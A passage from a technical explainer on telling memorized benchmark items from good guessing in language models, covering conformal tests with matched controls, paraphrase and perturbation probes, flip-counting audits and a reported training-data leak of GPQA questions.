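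Finally, a model can use what it remembers without reciting it. OpenAI began its audit after GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (Django versions), and then implemented it. It did not need to reproduce the patch, because a rough memory of Django's release history was enough to pass a test that a capable programmer without it would probably have failed.

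## Telling recall from good guessing

A model can reproduce a training text word for word without having memorized it, most simply when the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with the post-trained version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They asked it to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from the training data and of 3,000 entries that appeared after that data ends. The model repeated 70.1 percent of the training passages exactly and 70.6 percent of the later ones. Without the later entries for comparison, a researcher could report that 70 percent of the training passages were "extractable".

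More elaborate methods can have the same flaw as this prompt. In 2024, Schwarzschild and others proposed counting a sentence as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt, often gibberish, that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, with a slightly looser rule for success. They found a 14-token prompt for the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But they also found a 22-token prompt, containing several words of the target, for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, three years after the model's release. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but finding a shorter prompt is not evidence that it did.

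Both methods lack a measurement of how often they succeed on text the model never saw. Matched controls provide it.

### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison with controls into a decision rule, which they call a conformal test:

1. Fix the procedure, including the model, the prompt, the way the model generates text and the score. The score can be any number that rises when the model reproduces an item more readily, such as exact match, ROUGE-L or the probability of the true ending.
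2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, α, before seeing any scores.
3. Collect N controls that match the candidate (the item under test) in source, format and length. Near-copies of training text do not qualify.
4. Score the candidate and all the controls with the same procedure.
5. Count the controls that score at least as high as the candidate, and call this number C. The p-value is (1 + C) / (N + 1).
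6. Claim memorization if the p-value is no greater than α.

Suppose an auditor has written 99 new word problems in the style of the ferry question to use as controls, and accepts a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If three controls score at least as high as the ferry question, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04, and the auditor can claim that the model memorized the ferry question. If five do, the p-value is 0.06 and the auditor can't. At most four controls can score that high, so the ferry question must beat the fifth-highest control. In general, with N controls and an accepted false-positive rate of α, a candidate must score strictly higher than the K-th highest control, where K is α × (N + 1) rounded down.

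If the model never saw the ferry question, and the question is otherwise like the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places lead to a claim, so the chance of a false claim is 5 percent, however the scores are distributed, and ties can only make it smaller. The rule also needs no special exception for the "repeat after me" prompt. About 70 percent of the controls get a perfect score, so the threshold is a perfect score, and no candidate can exceed it.

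With N controls, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(N + 1), so 99 controls cannot support a false-positive rate under 1 percent. The 5 percent false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. A set that happens to score low makes the threshold too low. If the controls are independent draws and their scores don't tie, about 1 in 40 sets of 99 controls will give a true false-positive rate above 10 percent. The rate also applies to each question separately, so false claims add up when an auditor tests a whole benchmark.

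When the score is exact match, the test counts the controls that the model completes exactly. In the example with 99 controls, an exact completion supports a claim of recall only if that count is four or fewer. With the 30 problems of AIME 2025 as controls, the test at the 5 percent level would count Qwen2.5-Math-7B's exact completions of AIME 2024 problems as evidence of recall when the model is given 60 percent of the problem, but not when it is given 80 percent.

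### Ten tokens against fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They used 5,000 passages in the training data, from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue with the most probable token at each step.

| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced exactly | Control floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
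|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The control floor is the false-positive rate from the test's formula. The formula adds one to both the number of controls reproduced and the total number of controls, so the floor is slightly higher than the share of controls the model reproduced. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced one of 5,000 controls, which gives a floor of 2/5,001, or 0.04 percent.

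The controls show that good guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the 7.54 percent, but they don't identify which passages were guessed. Without controls, an audit would have attributed the whole 7.54 percent to memorization. At 50 tokens, guessing explains almost none of the completions. The model completed only one control, which was not a true control because it contained text from before the cutoff.

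The length of the ending matters because a guesser has to get every token right. If a model predicts each token of an unfamiliar text correctly 70 percent of the time, and the tokens are independent, it will guess a 10-token ending correctly about 3 percent of the time (0.7^10), but a 50-token ending only about twice in a hundred million attempts. Real tokens are not independent, and stock phrases make some long endings easy to guess, but length still has a very large effect.

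Exact match finds fewer memorized passages when the endings are longer. The model reproduced only 37 of the 5,000 training passages at that length. An auditor with grey-box access can recover much of what exact match misses by using the probability of the true ending as the score. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009 because the controls scored so low. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 2.64 percent of training passages with 50-token endings and 1.06 percent with 10-token endings, even though the model wrote out fewer of the longer endings in full. Auditors with only black-box access can't use this score.

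### Imperfect controls and failed candidates

If the model has trained on some of the control passages, they score high and raise the threshold, so the auditor misses real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token endings from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting.

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the auditor makes false claims of memorization. This is the greater danger for benchmark audits. For instance, questions in an old benchmark may end with stock phrases, while the newly written controls end in varied ways. An exam that publishes new questions in the same format every year offers better controls than most benchmarks have. Sometimes no good match exists. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock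 Holmes stories, because there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle. An auditor can still compare them with other detective fiction, but should report that the claim is relative to that looser baseline.

Failing the test, like failing a completion, is not evidence that the model has no memory of the item. The test limits false positives but does not estimate how many memorized items it misses.

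A black-box auditor can miss most of the text a model has memorized, even after many attempts to extract it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a book by the same author published after that data ended. They removed quotations of older works from the newer book and used its highest-scoring remaining passage as the threshold for memorization. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages the model would be likely to write out verbatim within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3 percent.

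### Medical questions rebuilt from their answer choices

A recent study of medical benchmarks shows why a baseline matters. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models only the answer choices of multiple-choice questions and a hint about the type of exam, then asked them to write the missing question. They used 2,576 questions from three public benchmarks. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each attempt matched the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, rebuilt 26.8 percent of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3 percent.

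The answer choices can make a clinical question guessable. If they are insulin, glucagon, cortisol and growth hormone, "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?" is a natural guess, because insulin lowers blood sugar and the others raise it. The judge could accept that guess even if the model had never seen the question. This weakens the main text's argument that a quarter is a substantial rate because nobody could guess a specific clinical question by chance.

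Nananukul and Kejriwal's follow-up checks support this explanation. They took 120 accepted reconstructions, ten from each model, and had Claude Opus 5.5 assess each one in two independent runs. Both runs rated 107 as inferable from the choices and standard textbook knowledge, and 10 as not testing the same point as the original. Neither run found a distinctive detail of an original question in any reconstruction. As Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge, this check is weaker than it looks because the reconstruction prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented patient details, so a model that remembered a patient's age and symptoms had little reason to include them.

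They also tried Golchin and Surdeanu's comparison between prompts with and without the dataset's name. Each model received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to supply the rest. The average ROUGE-L score was 22.4 out of 100 when the prompt named the dataset and 22.3 when it didn't. Six models did significantly better with the name and four did significantly worse. Near-verbatim completions were rare with either prompt: 10 out of 2,160 with the name and 4 out of 2,160 without it.

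On average, the models correctly answered 88.4 percent of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0 percent of the others. But an easy question is easier both to answer and to rebuild by guessing from its answer choices. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that had rebuilt it were no more likely to answer it correctly, within the precision of the data. The 7.4-point gap therefore reflects differences between questions and is not evidence that memory raised the models' scores.

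The benchmarks may still have been in the training data, since they are public and chat models often fail to recite text they have memorized. The study also didn't measure how often models could rebuild questions they had never seen, which would be the most useful comparison. Its negative controls tested only whether the judge accepted wrong matches. Testing models on the answer choices of newly written exam questions would supply the missing baseline. If models rebuilt a quarter of those too, the original result would be evidence only of medical knowledge.

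### Counting flips

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, designed a black-box audit that tries to separate recall from prediction one token at a time. It works on a whole dataset:

1. Choose a document from the dataset and a position in it.
2. Give the model the true text up to that position, and record whether it predicts the next token correctly.
3. Repeat the request with excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front.
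4. Record a flip if the added context changes the result. It "helps" if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and "hurts" if it does the reverse.
5. Divide the number of harmful flips by the number of all flips. A high score suggests that the model trained on the dataset.

The idea is that related text makes an unfamiliar document easier to predict, because it shows the model the vocabulary and format. It helps little with a memorized document and may interfere with recall. One of the paper's examples uses Pythia-410M, a small open model. On a patent text from the model's training data, related text helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, for a score of 0.85. On a patent from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09. CoDeC, an earlier grey-box method, measures the same effect through token probabilities.

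Only about one position in ten flips, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues therefore select up to 16 positions per document where the preceding words also occur in the added context, because predictions flip more often there. With 100 documents and two requests per position, auditing a dataset takes at most 3,200 requests.

In tests on 11 open models with known training data, the audit separated datasets in the training data from unseen ones with an average AUROC of 0.952. A prefix-completion test, which scored how far a 50-token continuation matched the original before its first error, reached 0.732. For single documents, the audit's AUROC fell to 0.780, and at a false-positive rate of 5 percent it detected only 17 percent of the documents that the models had trained on. The audit is therefore much better suited to detecting training on a whole dataset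 than on a single question.

The unseen datasets were mostly newer than the training data, so the two groups could differ in ways unrelated to whether the models had trained on them. A simple text classifier separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.718 without using the models at all. To test whether the audit relied on such differences, Lau and colleagues further trained copies of Pythia-410M on GSM8K, MBPP, both or neither, then audited each copy on both benchmarks.

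| Further training on | Score for GSM8K | Score for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The scores followed exposure, although a classifier could tell the two benchmarks apart perfectly from their text. This is strong evidence that the audit responds to training. But the copies went through each benchmark four times at the end of training. A stray web page would give much less exposure, so the experiment doesn't show that the audit would catch a light leak.

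### The same audit on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They had no record of what these models trained on, so they used AIME problems and Reddit posts from 2026 as controls. The audit gave no usable evidence of contamination for any of the five.

The main obstacle with the Claude models was the chat format. Lau and colleagues used the same workaround as the SWE-bench audit, placing the text at the start of the model's own reply. This had worked on open models, which predicted 72.6 percent of tokens correctly this way, compared with 74.1 percent from plain text and 1.6 percent when the text came in a user's message. The Claude models behaved much more like open models given the text in a user's message. Without the added context, about 93 percent of their replies commented on the text in an assistant's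 voice, and they produced the true token at only about 1 percent of positions. In most of the recorded flips, the wrong prediction was a reply of this kind, so the score depended mainly on which prompt got the model to continue the text. Opus 4.5 received the highest possible score on MATH-500, 1.00, based on three flips in one problem. Lau and colleagues do not treat the Claude results as evidence of contamination.

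The Kimi and DeepSeek models' scores did not clearly separate the datasets either. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 0.42 on Wikipedia text from an old and widely used training collection, and 0.48 on the Reddit posts from 2026, which it can't have seen. On MMLU, which has been public for years, none of the five models scored higher than it did on the controls.

Lau and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill at predicting common text. Context can correct a prediction only if the model would get it wrong without help. A model that predicts 60 of 100 tokens correctly on its own leaves 40 for the context to correct, but one that predicts 95 correctly leaves 5, so there are few flips to count even when the text is new. The scores on unseen text fit this explanation. They were below 0.1 for the small model in the table and mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 for the Kimi and DeepSeek models.

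The explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not fully account for the MMLU result. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 on MMLU, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.28. The narrow interval suggests a fair number of flips, and the low score means the context usually helped. Perhaps the added questions showed the model how MMLU lays out its answer choices, which could help it predict formatting tokens whether or not it remembered the question.

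### Why better models are harder to audit

As a model gets better at predicting text it has never seen, its correct guesses become harder to distinguish from recall. In the earlier calculation, a model that predicted 70 percent of tokens correctly could guess about 3 percent of 10-token endings. A model that predicted 90 percent correctly could guess about 35 percent of them, and roughly one 50-token ending in 200. A completion that is good evidence of memorization in the weaker model may therefore be very weak evidence in the stronger one.

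An audit without controls will then tend to find more "memorization" in each new model, even if exposure stays the same. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, models that scored higher on the benchmarks also tended to rebuild questions at a higher rate, with a correlation of 0.87. Either contamination or medical knowledge could produce that pattern. An audit with matched controls avoids the false claims because the controls' scores rise too, which raises the threshold. But the higher threshold also reduces the audit's power, since some items that the model has memorized no longer stand out.

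Longer endings help distinguish recall from guessing, if the benchmark's questions are long enough to provide them. Details that even a highly skilled model could not work out also help, such as the number that linked a SWE-bench task to its patch in the Gemini example. Mistakes in the original text may help even more. For example, one answer choice in MedMCQA, a benchmark in the medical study, contains the words "are fo same size". A better model is less likely to write "fo" by prediction, because "of" is clearly the right word. If a model reproduces the error without having seen it in the prompt, it has most likely memorized the text.

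## Paraphrase: asking the same question in other words

The paraphrase probe can test chat models that do not recite the questions they have memorized. The investigator rewords a question without changing its answer, then checks whether the model's behavior differs between the two wordings.

There are two ways to do this. An investigator can ask both versions and compare the model's accuracy or confidence, expecting it to do worse on the rewording if it relied on the original text. Or the investigator can show the original next to several rewordings and ask the model to pick it out. Inferring exposure from either result takes three premises:

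1. The rewording has the same meaning and difficulty as the original.
2. The model's memory of the question is tied to its wording.
3. The training data contained the original wording.

It is hard to keep a paraphrased question as difficult as the original. If a rewriter turns "a third as many on its second trip" into "12 on its second trip", the answer to the ferry question is still 48, but solving it no longer requires division.

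### Comparing confidence on two wordings

A model may answer both versions correctly and still be surer of the familiar one. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, therefore compare confidence instead of accuracy:

1. Another model rewords every question, with instructions to keep the meaning and all the numbers.
2. The tested model answers the original and the rewording.
3. It then sees each question again with its own answer, and judges whether that answer is correct. The probability it gives to "Yes" is its confidence.
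4. For each question, the investigator subtracts the confidence on the rewording from the confidence on the original.
5. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is above zero. With n questions, an average difference d and a standard deviation s, t = d / (s / √n). A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of contamination.

The third step needs grey-box access. Using the probability of the answer itself would be simpler, but after training on benchmark answers, Llama 2 gave its chosen option a probability close to 1 whether or not that option was correct.

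A small difference can be enough to flag a benchmark. If 400 questions have an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 0.02 / (0.2 / 20), or 2, and the p-value is about 0.02.

To check the method, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the answers to 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that came out after both models. The table gives the p-values.

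| Model | The 1,000 training questions | 400 other WMDP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, after the extra training | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, after the extra training | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2, original | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, original | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The test flagged the two real cases and no others, even with samples of 100 questions. By contrast, the guided-prompt comparison from *Time Travel in LLMs* flagged both original models as contaminated.

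The test checks only whether confidence is higher on the originals, so a p-value of 0.99 means that a test in the opposite direction would give 0.01. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the original Llama model's ten p-values all fell between 0.73 and 0.99. They present this as a sign of stability, but this model had trained on neither set of questions. It therefore seems to have been more confident about the rewordings for some reason other than exposure, and a bias in this direction hides exposure. The rewriter was also a Llama 2 7B chat model, so the tested model may have been more confident about text in its own style. That can't be the whole explanation, because the p-values were 0.99 when Mistral did the rewording. Perhaps both rewriters made the questions a little easier.

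Bad rewordings can push the result the other way. Two people checked samples of the Llama rewordings and accepted 89 percent in one set and 91 percent in the other. If a tenth of all the rewordings are bad and each lowers the tested model's confidence by 0.2, the average difference over the benchmark is 0.02, which was enough to flag the benchmark in the example above.

This makes the results on real benchmarks hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models on six benchmarks, and 24 of the 60 p-values were below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance. Exposure may well explain many of these, since the benchmarks were public and popular. But each benchmark has its own style, and a rewriter may damage some styles more than others. Rewording new questions written in the same style would show how large a difference to expect without exposure. Zhang and colleagues withhold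 the models' names, so others can't easily follow up the results.

### Picking out the original wording

*Data Contamination Quiz*, by Golchin and Surdeanu, turns the probe into a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 writes new versions of a dataset item by swapping words for synonyms, keeping the meaning and sentence structure. The quiz offers the original and three of these versions as options A to D, with "none of these" as option E. The tested model replies with a single letter, which doesn't trigger a filter against reproducing copyrighted text.

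A model that chose at random would pick the original 20 percent of the time, but models tend to favour certain positions. In one quiz on 100 items from AG News, a set of news articles, all four text options were synonym versions, so none was the original. GPT-4 chose A 29 times, E 71 times, and B, C and D never. If the original had been in position A, much of the score could have come from position alone.

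The correction for this bias has four steps:

1. Run the quiz without the originals, and find the positions among A to D that the model chooses less than 20 percent of the time.
2. Put the originals in each of those positions in turn, and run the quiz again each time.
3. Report the highest score as the maximum level of contamination.
4. Subtract chance to get the minimum. If the model picks the originals with frequency p and picked the same position with frequency q when they were absent, the minimum is (p − q) / (1 − q).

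On AG News, GPT-4 picked the originals 88 times in position B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D, so the maximum was 88 percent. Now suppose a model picks the originals only 14 times in 100, and had picked the same position 10 times in 100 when the originals were absent. The minimum is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 4.4 percent. These numbers match the range that Golchin and Surdeanu report for Llama 2 on IMDB film reviews.

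The correction only accounts for position. The original is also the only option written by a person rather than GPT-4. Swapping in synonyms often makes a sentence slightly unnatural, so a model that recognizes natural English might pick out the original without having seen it before.

Golchin and Surdeanu partly answered this objection with controlled tests. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were newer than the models. Each quiz then used 100 items, and all, half or none of them had been in the training set.

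| Model | Dataset | All exposed | Half exposed | None exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MeetingBank | 87% | 49% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | AuTexTification | 70% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 2 | MeetingBank | 85% | 48% | 2% |
| Llama 2 | AuTexTification | 74% | 47% | 2% |

The last column shows that these models could rarely find an original they had not trained on. Every estimate in the "half exposed" column is within three points of the truth, partly because errors cancel out. According to the paper's precision and recall figures, GPT-3.5 picked the original for 35 of the 50 exposed AuTexTification items and 13 of the 50 unexposed ones. The 15 misses and 13 false picks almost balance, so the total of 48 is close to the true 50. Across the four mixed quizzes, the models picked the original for 10 to 26 percent of unexposed items, well above the rates in the last column, and it is unclear why. The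 quiz is less reliable for individual items than for totals.

On seven public datasets, GPT-4's estimated contamination was 51 to 95 percent with the quiz and 0 to 15 percent with prefix completion. The quiz estimates are less reliable than the controlled results because GPT-4 wrote the wrong options and may recognize its own style. The tests with planted items also did not include GPT-4, so its rate of false picks is unknown. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the quiz estimate was 57 percent, while OpenAI's search of the training data had found about 25 percent. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the difference to contamination that the search missed. Such searches do miss a lot, but false picks could also explain the difference.

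The quiz can also fail when a model was trained to predict a question's answer but not the question's text, as in some post-training. Zhang and colleagues tested the quiz on a Llama model they had trained this way. The quiz correctly classified 50 percent of the trained items and 39 percent of the untrained ones, no better than guessing. PaCoST easily detected the same exposure.

### When the training data held rewordings

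Both probes test whether the model has learned the original wording. If the training data contained only rewordings, they may find no sign of contamination. This case is realistic, since Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents in Olmo 3's training data for 78 percent of CodeForces problems, and text filters catch few of these.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues showed that training on reworded test questions can raise benchmark scores. Their 13-billion-parameter model, trained this way, got scores comparable to GPT-4's. To detect such rewordings, they proposed searching the training data by meaning instead of wording, then having a language model judge the closest matches. This method requires access to the training data.

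Translation hides a copied test even better, because the translation may share no words with the original. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), Yao and colleagues trained models on translated test sets, which raised the models' scores on the originals and evaded the detection methods of the time. Their own detection method replaces the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the question easier, because the new options are usually irrelevant. But a model that has only memorized which answers are correct improves little, because it has memorized all the options as correct.

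Soofi S, an open German-English model released by a German research consortium in July 2026, was trained on reworded and translated test questions. Its training data included practice questions meant to teach it the format of 25 benchmarks, which the consortium had intended to draw only from the benchmarks' training splits. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) explains that the practice set also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, and from its Diamond subset, some in English and others in machine-translated German. GPQA has no training split, but the hosting site Hugging Face labels its only split "train", and the consortium's software selected questions by that label. People outside the project found the error by examining the released data.

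The leak had not been apparent from the scores. In the training phase that included these questions, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent. Other benchmark scores rose by similar amounts, and HumanEval gained 18.3 points. According to the original release, the data mixture gave the model a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture. The leaked questions may explain some of that lead, but measuring how much would require retraining the model without them.

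According to The Decoder, the consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for every model it had compared, and the ranking did not change. It now checks each dataset against a list of approved splits, which addresses the cause. It also screens training data for n-gram overlap with test questions, but this could easily miss rewordings and would miss most translations.

A paraphrase probe might have missed the problem too. The practice set contained rewordings, so there was no reason to expect the model to be more confident on the original wording than on a new one.

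### Variation across sampled answers

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, propose a test for this kind of contamination that doesn't compare wordings. They suggest that a model answering a question it has seen in another form sometimes follows a memorized solution and sometimes works more freely. If so, its answers should vary more between attempts than they do on an unfamiliar question.

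The investigator samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. For each answer, they take the k least probable tokens, add up their log probabilities, and divide the sum by the answer's length. The variance of this score across the answers measures contamination.

Mixing two kinds of answer raises the variance because their average scores differ. Suppose the score averages −0.1 when the model follows a memorized solution and −0.5 when it doesn't, with a variance of 0.01 in each case. If half the answers are of each kind, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.05, five times as high. But if the model follows the memorized solution every time, the variance is still 0.01. By this reasoning, the test should work best on partial memorization and could miss a question the model has completely memorized.

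The variance can also rise without any memorization. A question may have an easy solution and an awkward one, and an unexposed model may switch between them. Differences in answer length also affect the variance, because the score divides a sum over a fixed number of tokens by the length of the answer. A sum of −40 gives a score of −0.4 for a 100-token answer and −0.1 for a 400-token one.

Liang and colleagues tested the detection method on Qwen and Llama models they had trained on rewritten questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and SuperGPQA, which covers a wide range of subjects. On SuperGPQA, its AUROC was up to 0.22 higher than the best alternative they tried. However, one of their four ways of rewriting a question was to change its numbers and recalculate the solution. A model trained on such versions has practised solving the problem without necessarily seeing the original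 answer. The experiments therefore mix reworded contamination with ordinary practice on similar problems. The detection method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

### Answering without written reasoning

If a model can work out the ferry question step by step, its correct answer reveals nothing about whether it also remembers the answer. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, therefore make the model answer without any working. They call the method the Zero-CoT Probe, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer:

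1. A language model writes a reference version of each question, with a different story and different numbers but the same solution steps. Two other models must agree that its answer is correct.
2. The tested model has to answer both versions immediately. With an open model, the investigator starts its reply with "The final answer is". With a closed one, the prompt tells it to give only the answer.
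3. The investigator compares accuracy on the originals and the references, or, with grey-box access, the probability of the correct answer.

One original question describes a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book. The answer is 160. The reference version has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. A model that has memorized the first answer can give it without calculating, but it still has to calculate the second.

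Lan and colleagues tried this on two math language models whose developers had confirmed training them on the GSM8K and MATH training splits. The researchers also tested reworded questions that kept the original numbers. The table shows the models' accuracy when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Questions | Reference (new numbers) | Reworded (same numbers) | Original |
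|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 22.2% | 27.6% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 20.7% | 30.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 33.4% | 42.0% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 35.3% | 47.1% | 53.1% |

These figures are the best evidence here on whether memorization depends on wording. Between 57 and 71 percent of the models' advantage on the original questions remained after rewording, even though the story changed as well as the phrasing. Comparing only the originals with the rewordings would have shown a gap of 2 to 7 points and missed most of the effect. When the models wrote out their reasoning, even that gap nearly disappeared. Qwen answered 95.8 percent of the original GSM8K questions correctly, 94.6 percent of the rewordings and 96.2 percent of the references.

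Prefix completion depends much more on the exact wording. Qwen2.5-Math was given the first 40 percent of each MATH problem and 16 attempts to complete it. Its best attempts averaged a ROUGE-L of 0.62 on the original problems and 0.27 on the reworded ones.

The new numbers might be harder to handle without written reasoning. The near-equal scores with written reasoning don't rule this out, because a model that gets 96 percent right has little room to show a difference. A better check used GSM1K, a set of GSM8K-style school problems released after both models. Neither model did significantly better on the original GSM1K problems than on their reference versions, so changing the numbers did not by itself produce a gap on problems of this type.

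Lan and colleagues also tested models trained on rewordings. They split Omni-MATH in half and trained Qwen2.5-Math on six rewordings of every question in one half. Without written reasoning, the model then correctly answered 26.1 percent of that half's original questions, compared with 17.5 percent of the reference versions. On the other half, the figures were 13.8 and 12.3 percent. The probe therefore detected exposure to questions even though their original wording was not in the extra training data. A few stray copies would be harder to detect than six rewordings of every question.

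The paper reports its results as a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. For a p-value p below 1/e (about 0.37), it calculates B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and the confidence is B / (B + 1). A p-value of 0.05 gives 0.71 and one of 0.01 gives 0.89. For larger p-values, from 1/e up, the confidence is always 0.5. Lan and colleagues describe the confidence as the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand. But B is the strongest evidence for contamination that the p-value can support, so the confidence is an upper limit on that probability.

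They also use the confidence to measure how severe the contamination is, but it can't measure that because it depends on the number of questions. In one of their tests, accuracy was 28 percent on the originals and 18 percent on the references in samples of both 50 and 100 questions, but the confidence was 0.58 for the smaller sample and 0.79 for the larger.

In an audit of commercial models, the probe gave GPT-4o a confidence of 0.98 on MATH-500, where its accuracy was 38.0 percent on the originals and 32.9 percent on the references. GPT-5.1 got 0.55, and Lan and colleagues suggest that better filtering of its training data may explain this. The result is too weak to support that explanation, because the same accuracy comparison gave Qwen2.5-Math only 0.52 on MATH-500, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of those problems word for word when given the first 60 percent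 of each. The probe did flag Qwen when it used the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, but that measure was not available for GPT-5.1.

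## Perturbation: changing the numbers, names or conditions

The perturbation probe changes something the answer depends on. If the ferry carries 45 cars on its first trip instead of 36, the correct answer changes from 48 to 60, so a model that repeats a memorized 48 is wrong. A model that has memorized the answer can still get a reworded question right, because rewording leaves the answer unchanged.

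A lower score on the changed versions suggests that the model was using stored information, provided that:

1. The changed questions are as hard as the originals.
2. The new answer key is correct.
3. Nothing else about the change makes the model fail.

Wei and colleagues' experiment with planted WinoGrande items showed that the effect is real, but it is difficult to show that a particular drop has this cause.

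### Turning a question into a template

Writing changed versions by hand is slow, so investigators often turn each question into a template that can produce many of them. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, did this for GSM8K. Applied to the ferry question, their procedure would run as follows:

1. A language model finds the values that can vary and replaces them with placeholders, so "36 cars" becomes "{cars} cars".
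2. It writes a short program that computes the answer, here `cars + cars / 3`.
3. Experts check that the placeholders match the program's inputs, and that the program returns the original answer, 48, for the original value, 36. If not, the language model tries again.
4. The language model proposes a range for each value, and people correct it. The number of cars must be a multiple of 3, and a ferry can't carry 9,000.
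5. For each new test, a computer draws values from the ranges, fills in the template and runs the program to get the answer.

Running the program on the original value does not catch every mistake. The program `cars + 12` also returns 48 for 36 cars but is wrong for any other number, so someone has to read the programs too. Qian and colleagues had experts read them, and the experts corrected about 15 percent. People also changed about 60 percent of the proposed ranges. For example, one question involves some bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white, but the proposed range allowed odd numbers of blue bolts, which would require half a bolt of white. Qian and colleagues also found seven wrong answers in GSM8K itself.

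Many multiple-choice questions contain no numbers to change, so Qian and colleagues replaced the answer options. For "Which technology was developed most recently?", the correct option could change from a cellular telephone to a drone, and the wrong ones to a typewriter or a steam engine.

### Harder numbers

All 15 models that Qian and colleagues tested on GSM8K scored much lower when the problems had new values. GPT-4o fell from 81.6 to 62.1 percent, and Llama 3 Instruct 8B from 75.8 to 39.4 percent. The researchers concluded that many of the models had probably trained on GSM8K.

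The new numbers often made the arithmetic harder, though. One question originally asked for the price of 2 shirts at $30 each with a 40 percent discount, and the new version has 52 shirts at $13 each with a 59 percent discount. Llama set up the calculation correctly but got 0.59 × 676 wrong. A model that had never seen either question could easily make the same mistake. Llama also made errors unrelated to arithmetic. In a question about a girl who saves what is left of her pocket money, it added up what she spent on lollipops and ignored the pocket money. The overall drop includes both kinds of error, so it can't be read as a measure of contamination.

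Replacing the answer options in ARC, a set of school science questions, lowered scores by only two to seven points. This could mean that ARC had leaked less than GSM8K, or that replacing options doesn't make a question much harder.

Keeping the new values close to the old ones makes the comparison fairer. Testing the same kind of change on questions the model can't have seen is better still, because it directly measures how the change affects difficulty. Lan and colleagues did this with GSM1K and found no significant gap.

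### A paired test on 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions in their original and changed forms, with these results:

| | Changed form right | Changed form wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 140 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 |

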